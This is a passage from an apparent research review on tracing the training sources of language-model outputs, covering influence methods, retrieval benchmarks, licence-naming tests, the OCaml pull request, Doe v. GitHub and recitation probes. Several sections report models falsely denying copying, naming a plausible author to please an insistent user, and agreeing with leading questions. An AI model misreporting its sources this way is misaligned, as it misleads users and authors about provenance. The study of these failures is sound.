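Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, November 2026) used the LDS to test MAGIC, a trajectory method that calculates the first-order effect of each training example exactly. They trained small models on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the running total inside the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, until 44.7% of the calculated effects were too large for the computer to represent. When they limited this growth, every value was finite, but the LDS was only 0.17 to 0.22, no better than chance given how few subsets they tested.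 Over windows of 100 steps, the LDS was 0.86 to 0.99.

Even the accurate scores applied only to one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the ranking of individual pieces of text had almost no correlation with the original ranking (at most 0.09). The kinds of text that mattered stayed the same. Deleting worked examples left a model unable to solve any of 200 test problems, while models that lost the same amount of random text solved 148 on average. So it may be possible to identify reliably what kind of document taught a model something, even when the specific document would differ in another training run. A dispute about a deployed model concerns the run that produced it, and only the developer is likely to have the records of that run.

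In retrieval tests, which are simpler, researchers train a model on invented facts, ask it about them, and count how many of the documents that state each fact rank near the top. Earlier retrieval tests gave conflicting results on whether gradient methods beat BM25, the standard keyword search, and they differed in so many ways that nobody could tell why.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods by varying one factor at a time. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on facts such as the output of a made-up constant function. With one document per fact, a gradient method called TRAK found about 90% of the sources. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, while another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding decoys phrased like the question but describing a different function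 reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, did well throughout because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the documents.

Part of the trouble is that these methods average over a whole document when only a few tokens state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability *p*, then

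gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its log-odds gradient, so the tokens that the model has learned best count least. That is especially unfortunate for memorized text, where the model is confident about nearly every token. In one setting with decoys, simple gradient matching found 1% of the sources. Switching to the log-odds loss raised this to 35%, and also scoring each document by its top ten tokens raised it to 100%.

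Yu and colleagues then tried both changes on an existing benchmark, where they removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. The new loss again helped a great deal. For TRAK, it increased the drop in the model's accuracy from 8% to 40%. Using only the top ten tokens had raised retrieval from 35% to 100% in the other test, but here, with the new loss already in use, it changed the drop by at most six points, sometimes reducing it.

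Retraining tests and retrieval tests can give different results for the same method. A retraining test checks whether removing the documents the method found changes the output, while a retrieval test checks whether those documents state the answer. If 50 documents state a fact, removing one of them may not change the output, but a retrieval test counts each one as correct. A document can also help a model reach an answer without stating it.

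In a paper from November, Sindlinger and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia, and it learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. They then deleted the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained again. The new model lost only 261 of the 660. The filter may have missed some supporting sentences, and the model could sometimes guess because the test was multiple choice. Even so, many facts did not depend on the sentences that a retrieval test would count as their sources.

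For the facts that did disappear, only 19% of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact. Another 66% mentioned just one, such as a sentence about Paris for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Some high-scoring texts were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", because the scoring gives extra weight to a single mention in a very short text.

Sindlinger and colleagues also compared the methods with BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query. For sentences like "the boy hurt himself", all of BM25's top ten results contained the right grammatical pattern, compared with at most 30% for the gradient methods. BM25 could find the pattern by matching the words "himself" and "herself". For sentences like "there are few cars", the gradient methods reached 86% and BM25 did worse, probably because the words are so common. The gradient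 methods also did better on facts, partly because of the scoring. The researchers ranked documents by how much better they matched a true sentence than a false one, so if the two sentences differed only in "France" and "Germany", BM25 could use only those words. It did much better when it could use the whole true sentence.

BM25 works better when the output shares distinctive words with its source, as most verbatim and lightly edited copies do. It also needs far less compute. Gradient methods are more useful when the shared feature is a pattern of common words. It is unclear whether they can find the source of a thoroughly reworded passage or a borrowed idea, because these experiments tested facts, rules and grammar. Open-ended writing may have no right answer to score against. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that such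 text can combine facts, style and structure that don't come from any single document.

### DataDignity's invented encyclopedia

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces a retrieval test that is harder to pass by keyword matching. Its collection, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles that three language models wrote about invented people, places and concepts. It also contains paraphrases of the articles, texts that put the same facts in a different setting, and decoys. The decoys keep each article's topic, name and much of its wording but remove or change the facts that answer the test questions.

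The researchers at Microsoft further trained nine open models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, on FakeWiki and asked them short questions about it. An attribution method then ranked the documents by how well they supported the model's answer, and it succeeded if its top ten included any genuine version of the source. Some questions were plain. In others, the researchers replaced words using a code, made the question part of a role-play, surrounded it with irrelevant text, or asked it indirectly.

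They compared eleven text search methods with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines text similarity with a comparison between the model's internal activity as it reads a document and the words of its answer. ScoringModel is a small neural network trained to match answers to their sources and reject the decoys. The table shows the percentage of successful searches, averaged over the nine models. The text search column uses the best of the eleven methods for each model and type of question.

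| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Coded words | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type. It was trained on answers whose sources were known, and an outside auditor would not have such answers. The test used different articles from the same collection. SteerFuse needs no such training, but combining its two signals was only two points better on average than using the stronger one alone.

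The comparison didn't include BM25 or any gradient-based method, so it can't show how they compare. Every question also had a source among the candidates, so a method that always returns ten documents could do well on this test and still give an auditor ten documents that weren't sources when the model had made something up.

The test also doesn't measure whether a document caused an answer. The models trained on several versions of each fact, so removing one version might not change the answer. They also trained on the decoys, which may have taught them about the topic even though the test counts a decoy as a wrong answer. Li and colleagues likewise describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports an answer, not that it caused the answer.

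### When no single source matters

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published a study of image generators that avoids estimates. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how they built each generator from many smaller components and trained each component on a different subset of the data. To find out what the generator would have produced without a certain image, they switched off every component trained on that image. This left them with a working model that had not been trained on the image, and they did not need to retrain it.

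Dai and Gifford tested 24 image generators, trained on collections of 256 to more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, they removed the training images one at a time and measured the largest change that any removal caused. The more images a generator had trained on, the less any one of them mattered, an effect Dai and Gifford call attribution decay. In the largest collections, removing a single image, or even all the works of one artist, often made no visible difference.

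The researchers found the same decay when they trained 1,282 separate models at a small scale, leaving out images and retraining each time, so the decay isn't just a result of using a generator made of many parts, which dilutes each image by design. It also persisted when they removed a fixed fraction of the data each time, so it isn't just a result of one image being a smaller share of a bigger collection.

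How far this carries over to text is an open question, as MIT acknowledges. Speck and Shepard's result for Gizmo Harrington fits the same pattern, but it concerns one passage that a small model saw once, early in training. Language models do sometimes recite training text, and Llama's near-exact copy of *Harry Potter* can't be a blend in which no source mattered. But there must be many copies and quotations of the book online, so removing any one of them might well have changed nothing, and a test that removes one document at a time could fail to identify any source.

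Even removing all of an artist's work from the training data can leave traces of it. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026), Dai considers a generator trained without any of David Hockney's paintings. It might still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if parodies or glimpses of the painting remained in the data. Hockney would then have influenced the output indirectly, and removing his own works would not reveal that influence.

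Gifford thinks the findings bear on whether generated images are derivative works, since an output that depends on no particular source looks more like a new creation. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann concludes more cautiously that attribution will probably fail for the models people care about and that courts will need other ways to assess copying. For text, Grimmelmann's reading seems better, because people can recognize several hundred pages of Orwell as his without an influence score.

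A provenance report should distinguish between "no single document mattered" and "no work mattered", because a work can have many copies and imitations in the training data. If removing any one work with all its copies and imitations would leave the output unchanged, and the output doesn't closely resemble anything in particular, there is no source to name. This is probably true of much ordinary writing by language models. In these cases, a model can truthfully say there is no source to name, but it gives a false report if it names a plausible author to satisfy an insistent user.

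### Using attribution to check a report

When a model names a source, a checker can use an attribution method to score that work against similar works the model did not name, instead of searching billions of documents. If the named work scores no higher than the others, the method does not support the model's claim. If it scores much higher, the best next step is to remove the work and its near-copies from the training data, retrain with several random seeds, and see whether the output still appears.

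Researchers can now estimate which training documents caused an output with small models, or with documents added to an open model by fine-tuning, where a training run takes little enough compute to repeat. For the largest commercial models, only the developer has the weights and the training data. Trajectory methods also require checkpoints and a record of the order of the training data, and the developer may not have kept either.

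Scoring documents without retraining the model takes less computation, but still a lot. Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran several gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion weights using four high-end graphics processors, but each speed test covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens. The training data for OLMo 2 32B is about 17.5 million times larger. Yu and colleagues needed about 2,400 hours of processor time for their main comparison, even though they used a much smaller model and synthetic datasets. Researchers can store gradients and reuse them for many questions, but they still have to process the training data once.

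One way to reduce the computation is to shortlist documents with a keyword search or a tool like OLMoTrace and calculate influence scores only for those. But the shortlist may leave out the documents that a gradient method would have ranked highest. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models and found little agreement between those based on gradients, internal activity, text embeddings and shared words. They advise against using one type of method to shortlist documents for another. They also warn that someone could pick whichever method supports their claim, so both sides in a dispute should agree on the method before anyone sees the scores.

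A high influence score, even from a good method, doesn't prove copying. The document may have taught the model a format, a grammatical pattern or a fact about one of the names in the output. It may not even have the effect the score predicts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence scores to pick the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most increase or decrease four models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples, or counting them double, didn't reliably change the models' behavior in the predicted direction, and often worked no better than doing the same to random examples. The scores had still found unusually influential examples, since rewriting the answers in them changed the models' behavior much more than rewriting the answers in random ones did.

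A low influence score doesn't rule out copying either, because the training data may contain duplicates of the source, or the model may have learned the source so well that its gradients nearly vanished. A long passage that matches a work in the training data, in wording too distinctive to be chance, is stronger evidence of copying than any influence score. Attribution is most useful when the text matches less closely, but researchers have tested it least in those cases.

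## Asking models about the sources of their outputs

Searches, clone detectors and influence estimates can trace an output without asking the model, but a user who wants to know where some code came from is more likely to ask the model that wrote it. Code is convenient for checking the model's answer because open-source files often have their author and licence at the top.

### Naming the licence of copied code

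In *LiCoEval*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether 14 language models could name the licence of code they had copied. The researchers didn't know what most of these models had trained on, so they borrowed the standard of striking similarity from copyright law. Under this standard, a court can infer copying without proof of access if two works are so alike that nobody could have produced the second independently.

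To put numbers on it, the researchers used WizardCoder, a model with 15 billion weights and public training data. They gave it the openings of 10,000 Python functions from that data and of 10,000 functions that weren't in it, then compared its completions with the originals. A few of the unseen functions came out identical anyway, so a similarity score wasn't enough on its own. They settled on four conditions:

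- The original function's body is longer than ten lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code, is above 3.
- The two texts score above 0.6 on at least one of three standard measures of similarity.
- At least one comment is identical in both.

In the first test, 24 outputs met all four conditions, and all of them matched functions from the training data. A second test, with 20,000 more functions and two models, produced 33 such outputs, again all matching the training data. Five programmers and three lawyers then compared those 33 outputs with the functions they matched, and on average ruled out independent creation for 32. But they saw only pairs that had met the four conditions, so their agreement doesn't show where they would have set the standard themselves.

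The standard misses a lot of copying, but it rarely flags original code. One output scored 0.88 for similarity but failed because the function had too few branches and no matching comments. None of the 10,000 unseen functions in the first test met the standard, so WizardCoder's true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

For the benchmark itself, Xu and colleagues collected 4,187 functions from widely reused files with a clear licence. Each model completed each function, and if the result was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model for the licence. The table shows six of the models and the total for all 14. (Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, set few conditions on reuse.)

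| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Correct licence, permissive | Correct licence, copyleft |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 (0.48%) | 95% of 20 | No cases |
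| All 14 models | 435 (0.74%) | About 61% of 410 | 2 of 25 |

GPT-4o may have scored 85% by guessing rather than by knowing its sources. Apache 2.0 covers 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would get about that share of the permissive cases right and all of the copyleft cases wrong, which is almost exactly GPT-4o's result. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out admissions of copying copyleft code. Reading the wrong answers would help distinguish the two explanations, since a filter should produce evasions and guessing should produce "Apache 2.0". Claude's correct copyleft answers are harder to explain as guesses, but there are only two of them.

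Copyleft functions make up 27% of the benchmark but only 6% of the code that the models reproduced. Much of that difference could be because developers leave copyleft files out of the training data. StarCoder2's developers checked licences file by file, and their model reproduced no copyleft functions.

The benchmark's overall score is less useful than the separate figures because it treats missing data as a perfect result. Llama 3 8B reproduced one function, named the wrong licence and scored 0.714, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only model to name any copyleft licence correctly, scored 0.571. The researchers asked only about copied code, so the results don't measure how often a model would attach somebody's licence to original work.

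It's also not entirely clear whether the models could see the licence notices. The paper says the prompts included the comments at the top of the file, where the licence is, so a model could have read the answer instead of remembering it. But the researchers probably removed the notices, because the shortest prompts had only two lines and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 is unlikely to have got every licence wrong with the notices visible. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do better or worse.

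### Links found after the fact

An assistant with web access can offer a link instead of a name. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) gave Bing CoPilot and Gemini 278 programming tasks that had known solutions on the web. They excluded code so simple that anyone might write it the same way. For the rest, they checked by hand whether any link led to code the assistant's version could have come from, looking especially at names and text strings. Bing CoPilot gave at least one such link for 115 of 175 tasks (66%), and Gemini for 11 of 173 (6%).

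For about half of the tasks, Gemini gave links only after a follow-up. When the researchers asked for "the sources", they often got replies such as "The code snippet I provided is written by me". Asking where to find "more information about this code" worked better, but that question is easier because a link to a good tutorial answers it whether or not the code came from that tutorial.

For 44 of Bing CoPilot's 175 tasks, more than one link led to matching code, so a programmer who wanted to credit the author would have had to choose among them. Forty-nine of its links went to Getty Images, a photo agency.

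Automated comparison couldn't fully replace the manual check. One linked page about regular expressions had exactly the same code structure as Bing CoPilot's answer, but the researchers rejected it as the source because names, values and comments differed. Another page contained matching code but explained it piece by piece, and the clone detector found no match.

Bifolco and colleagues think that both assistants searched for the links after writing the code, though they couldn't observe this. A link found that way shows only that a matching page exists, as GitHub Copilot's notices do. If the assistant had fetched the page before writing the code, the link could accurately record copying from context. Only a model that names the page without web access gives any evidence of remembering it. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, gave no links even when the researchers asked for them directly.

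Better evidence came from one case, in which Bing CoPilot's code for a Python task itself included the address of a page on the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks. One of the links Bing CoPilot gave also led to identical code on that site. The address makes it very likely that the code came from there, but it doesn't show whether the model recalled the tutorial from training or found it by searching the web. To help tell these apart, a researcher could ask the model for the source of its code with web access off, then paste in someone else's code and ask for its source with web access on. If links appear only in the second run, they come from searching.

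### Recognizing a text

A model that can't name a source might still recognize the text. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues tested this on six models released in 2023 and 2024. They used short passages from about 100 scientific papers from late 2020, which the models had probably trained on, and about 100 published after the models' training cutoffs.

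For each paper, the model received the title and three passages: a real passage from the paper, a paraphrase of it, and a random passage from the collection. The model ranked them by how likely each was to appear in the paper. The researchers took a completely correct ranking as a sign that the model had trained on the paper. Random guessing would get the ranking right about 17% of the time.

GPT-4o ranked the passages correctly for 45.9% of the older papers and 32.3% of the newer ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 46.9% and 34.4%. With so few papers, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance, and the other four models did slightly worse on the older papers, which they had probably trained on, than on the newer ones. When the researchers repeated the test with old and new versions of about 200 Wikipedia articles, the gap was never more than about six percentage points.

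The models also rated each passage from 0 to 10. For both old and new papers, the real passage and its paraphrase typically got 8 to 10, and the random passage got 0 to 3. GPT-4o put them in the right order for 68.0% of the older papers and 74.3% of the newer ones. The ratings apparently measured how well a passage suited the title, which a model can judge without having seen the paper.

DE-COP, an older test, asks a model to pick the real passage from a set that also contains three paraphrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly for 91.8% of the older papers and 82.3% of the newer ones. Without the newer papers as a control group, the first result would misleadingly look like excellent memory.

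These results concern exposure to text, most of which the models hadn't memorized. When Janicki and colleagues gave the models the start of a passage from an older paper and asked for the rest, almost none of the continuations came close to the original. A model may be better at recognizing text that it can recite, which is the kind that matters most for a provenance report.

### Mistaking recall for ability

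Memorization might also lead a model to misjudge what it can solve. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked four models to write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that the models were confident they could solve. The researchers then altered each problem three times, replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and changing the numbers by about 15%. Each model then had to solve 408 altered problems or declare them beyond its ability.

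GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each declared 79% of the altered problems infeasible, Mistral Large 58% (96% for science problems), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models drew their confidence from memorized solutions and mistook this for an ability to reason. If so, some false denials about memorized solutions could be sincere.

However, the experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't measure whether the models had memorized the original problems. The changes may also have damaged some of the problems. For example, if every number in a problem changes by about 15%, percentages may no longer add up to 100. The researchers checked only a tenth of the altered problems by hand. A better test would compare performance on problems known to be in the training data with performance on equally hard new ones.

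### The OCaml pull request

In November 2025, a programmer offered about 13,000 lines of code to the maintainers of the OCaml programming language. The code would let a debugger follow OCaml programs on a Mac, using DWARF, a standard format for debugging information. Claude Code had written most of it, and some of the files credited a developer who had not submitted them.

The contributor had already discussed the plan in a forum thread, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!* One member asked why the first draft used version 4 of DWARF rather than version 5. Another suggested, half joking, that the choice came from Claude's training data, since someone had proposed DWARF 4 support for OCaml in 2016. The contributor said that version 5 was less widespread and had something to do with a program crashing on the Mac. A third member pointed to existing work on DWARF 5 in OxCaml,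 a version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street, and suggested helping with that instead.

The contributor went ahead, switched to version 5, and announced the result in a second thread, *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. A developer with a similar project replied that it seemed to be "largely a copy of the work done in OxCaml", and listed design choices the two shared and features both lacked. The missing features are the more interesting evidence, because two programmers who implement the same standard have to include many of the same things but have less reason to leave out the same things, unless those are the hardest parts.

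The contributor answered that the question was how the code had come about, not where it came from. They said that Claude had written most of it over several days, that OpenAI's Codex had reviewed it and written roughly the last 10%, and that they had directed the work but written none of the code themselves. They had also asked an AI for a "code attribution analysis", which reported substantial differences from the existing code.

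That analysis could be correct and still not answer the accusation, because it only addresses similarity. A model can compare two sets of files without knowing what Claude drew on when it wrote one of them. Neither thread establishes whether Claude had opened the OxCaml files, learned them in training, or done neither. A log of the files Claude read, like the one Blanchard published for chardet, could at least show whether it had opened them.

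The name in the files may be better evidence of where the code came from. Claude could have reproduced the name along with that developer's code. But the contributor also regularly told Claude to follow the OCaml code base's practices, so it could have imitated the credits in neighbouring files. Checking whether the credited developer wrote matching code elsewhere would show which happened. If the developer did, the credit was an unprompted but truthful report of the code's source, and more informative than the analysis the contributor requested.

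The maintainers' replies, as the contributor quotes them in the second thread, were mainly about process. They wrote that the long-standing difficulty was finding an approach with a reasonable maintenance burden, that the two sides developed software in incompatible ways, and that OCaml had no clear policy on AI-assisted contributions. The contributor decided to use AI on personal projects instead.

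### How the reports go wrong

Models can fail at this task in quite different ways, and each shows up differently in a test.

| Failure | What the model does | How a test reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket denial | Claims to have written everything itself | It never admits to copying, even for famous passages |
| Default guess | Names the most common source or licence | It does no better than a constant answer and misses nearly all the rarer sources |
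| Invented citation | Names a work that doesn't exist or doesn't contain the passage | A search for the work, or for the passage in it, fails |
| Search result in place of memory | Links to a page found after the output was finished | The links disappear without web access and appear for other people's code |
| False familiarity | Claims to know any text that fits its subject | It "recognizes" text from after its training cutoff just as often |
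| Agreement | Accepts whatever the question suggests | Its answer about the same output changes with the wording |

Invented citations are a particular risk when a model has to write links from memory, which is one reason assistants search for them instead.

A model's tendency to agree with the question is easy to miss because a leading question can produce a high score. Suppose a researcher asks a model about 100 copied passages and 100 original ones. When asked "You copied this, didn't you?", the model answers yes for 95 of the copies and 90 of the originals. When asked "You wrote this yourself, didn't you?", it reports copying for 10 of the copies and 5 of the originals. The first question alone gives a recall of 95%. But the rate at which the model reports copying differs by 85 percentage points between the two questions, and by only five between copied and original passages.

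The same method works for named sources. The researcher suggests the true author for some passages and a plausible wrong author for others. If the model accepts both equally often, its answers depend on the researcher's suggestion and not on who wrote the passage.

None of these patterns shows whether the model had accurate information about its sources. Blanket denial, for instance, could occur because the model lacks that information, because training discouraged admissions, or because the developer later added a filter. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to vary the pressure on the model or examine its internal activity.

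### Doe v. GitHub

Open-source licences commonly require anyone who copies the code to include the author's name and copyright notice. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI because Copilot could reproduce their code without either. Their complaint included examples of Copilot's output that they called "essentially verbatim".

They relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law. That section forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name or a licence. They did not claim that Copilot's output infringed their copyright, as EFF (2025), a digital rights group, pointed out. The district court dismissed the section 1202(b) claim. According to Sinatra (2024), in *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*, the court reasoned that the section applies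 only if the work without this information is identical to the original.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on September 16, 2026. Miller (2026) wrote for the court that Copilot creates new works that never contained copyright information, rather than removing that information from a copy of an existing work. A person who downloads a file and deletes its copyright notice has removed something from a copy. Copilot instead generates text from patterns it learned in training, so on the court's reasoning, it does not remove a notice by failing to generate one.

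Lawyers had disagreed about how much the section demands. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026), a law review note published six months before the ruling, described it as requiring anyone who copies a work to copy its notice too. STM, an association of academic publishers, joined the Authors Guild and others in arguing that the district court's demand for identical copies contradicted the law's wording and purpose. EFF, which had filed a brief on the other side, welcomed the decision in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) as a win for internet users and programmers.

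The court declined to consider the programmers' "input" theory, that the companies had also broken the law earlier by removing notices from code while preparing it for training. The programmers had forfeited this theory. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it. Two claims for breach of contract remain in the case. The court did not decide whether Copilot's near-verbatim output infringes copyright, because the programmers never claimed infringement.

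A model's failure to identify the source of its code therefore does not by itself violate section 1202(b), at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. A programmer who publishes that code may still have to comply with the original licence, and will often have to find its terms without the model's help.

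## Checking the report against the model's internal activity

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for signs of recitation in its internal activity and compare them with the model's report. As the model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token. Recitation might be detectable from the activations or from these probabilities.

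### Why confidence isn't enough

High probabilities are a poor sign of recitation, because chat models assign high probabilities to most of what they write, so a recited sentence would hardly stand out. G. and Lindsey (2026) measured this in *From Simulation to Enaction* using entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one token. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own answers, which roughly means giving one token a probability above 99%. The median on ordinary web text was 1.74 nats.

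It helps to compare the model with a second one that knows the same kind of text but has seen less of the suspected source. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* does this for each token:

signal = log(probability from the model / probability from the reference model)

In the ferryman story, any good model might predict "one" after "In the blue", but only a model that has memorized the story is likely to predict "blue" after "In the". If the model that memorized the story gives "one" a probability of 95% and the other model gives it 90%, the signal is 0.05. If they give "blue" probabilities of 90% and 1%, the signal is 4.5.

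The researchers tested this on text they knew was in the training data. They tried to identify the tokens that training on a passage had made much easier to predict. The signal scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while the model's confidence alone scored 0.48.

The comparison needs a reference model, which the model being questioned doesn't have. But the researchers also derived a probe that reads only the model's own activations. Adjusting the activations wherever the probe fired cut the share of test sequences that Pythia 6.9B, an open model, reproduced word for word from 89% to 7%. It also made the model's predictions on other text considerably worse, so the probe was probably detecting more than recitation.

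Probabilities are even weaker evidence that a model was trained on a text it did not memorize. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compared two open model families whose training data contained the same sentences different numbers of times. How often a sentence appeared in a family's training data only slightly affected how easily that family predicted it. In over 90% of pairs, the original sentence was easier to predict than an edited version, but editing can also make a sentence less natural and therefore harder to predict.

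### Training a probe for recitation

Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained a probe on Pythia 1B in five steps:

1. Collect 100 texts that the model continues correctly with very high confidence, such as speeches, Bible passages, licences and nursery rhymes. Match each with a similar text that the model doesn't know.
2. Label 10,000 tokens by hand, half of them memorized, using at most 100 from any text.
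3. Record the activations and find the neurons that best separate the two groups. One neuron in layer 10 did this with 99% accuracy by itself.
4. Use a reliable neuron to label a much larger collection of 200,000 documents, keeping only runs of at least ten tokens. This gave a million memorized tokens and a million others.
5. Train a small classifier on the activations for these tokens, then test it on tokens it hasn't seen.

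The probe was 99.9% accurate. A probe trained this way could succeed by learning what a licence or a famous speech looks like, so Slonski also tested it on memorized and unmemorized texts of the same kinds, and accuracy stayed near 100%.

The labels are weak evidence of memorization. A text counted as memorized if the model continued it confidently or, in the larger collection, if one neuron responded to it. The 99.9% therefore mostly measures agreement with that neuron, not with a search of the training data. Slonski tried to keep the neuron from tracking only the model's certainty by including repeated text and recalled facts among the unmemorized examples. The probe still wrongly flagged some stock phrases. Of 1,000 sequences it flagged even though the model predicted them badly, 18% were disclaimers or phrases like "Click here to".

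A balanced test also understates the share of flagged tokens that would be false alarms when recitation is rare. If 2% of tokens are recited and a probe correctly classifies about 99% of both recited and original tokens, about a third of the tokens it flags will be original. Requiring a long run of flagged tokens would remove many of these errors.

It is less clear how well a probe would transfer to new sources. A good test would be to train the probe without any poems, for example, and then try it on poems. There are some signs that different kinds of text share underlying mechanisms. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, traced the parts of a model that start and continue a recitation. Mechanisms that prevent recitation carried over well between kinds of text, but those that start it depended more on context.

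*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* found that a small set of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) mattered for reciting most kinds of text. These heads were distributed across layers differently in different model families, so each family would probably need its own probe. The study also added noise to the activations of 20 models. Later layers removed some of the noise, but they removed less when the model was processing memorized text, which suggests that recitation depends on more fragile pathways.

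Recalling text from training and copying it from the prompt also produce different internal activity. Slonski trained a second probe to detect text repeated from earlier in the prompt. A memorized speech normally scored 98.6 out of 100 on the recitation probe and 2.5 on the repetition probe. With five exact copies of the speech in the prompt, the scores were 40.8 and 100. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses probes to tell whether a factual answer came from the prompt or the model's weights.

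The closest test of paraphrased reproduction gave discouraging results. Slonski rewrote memorized speeches with synonyms, and the probe's recitation score for them fell from 98.6 to 4.2. But the prompt also contained five other synonym versions of each speech. Those versions alone lowered the score of the unchanged speech to 47.2, so the effect of rewording alone is unknown. The model still predicted the reworded speeches better than unfamiliar speeches treated the same way, so it probably retained some memory of them that the probe didn't detect.

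### Recognizing a name

A model's activations may also indicate whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found some that respond when the model can recall facts about a person or thing. Changing these features could make the model refuse questions about familiar people or invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

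A feature that activates on mentions of Winston Smith could help a model identify *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a source. But it should activate just as well on an original essay about the character, and it wouldn't help with a recited paragraph that contains no familiar name. A model that relied on it might wrongly report copying when it writes about a famous subject, and wrongly deny copying when it recites an obscure author.

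### When the signal and the report disagree

Suppose researchers have a reliable probe and a passage that they know is copied. There are four possible results:

| | True report ("copied") | False report ("original") |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal present** | The model may have used the signal, or may have recognized the passage in another way | The model failed to use the signal or failed to say what it indicated |
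| **Signal absent** | The model guessed, or used information that the probe missed | The model probably didn't know |

If a model falsely denies copying when the signal is present, it may be lying, or it may have no way of using the signal. A probe is a separate program that learns from labelled examples which activations matter, but the model itself may not have been trained to connect those activations to the word "copied".

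In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read from a model's activations and what the model can report. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences, altered its activations while it read one of them, and asked it to identify that sentence. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model answered correctly 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. By the end of the base model's training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%.

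The probe also worked on networks with random weights, though less well (37.2% before any training). An untrained network has learned nothing, so a readable signal isn't enough to show that a model has knowledge it could report. A poor report also doesn't prove inability, since the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers altered its activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

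The gap between probes and models' answers also exists for ordinary facts. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models on facts traceable to their training data. For rare facts, a probe scored 84% and the models' answers scored 54%, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

Ye and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers were right. The figures don't really support the paper's conclusion that the models judged themselves reliably on material from their training data. The largest model judged its answers to academic questions correctly 84% of the time, but 83% of those answers were right, so approving every answer would have scored almost as well. On questions about events after its training, it judged 53% to 55% of its answers correctly, slightly fewer than if it had rejected them all.

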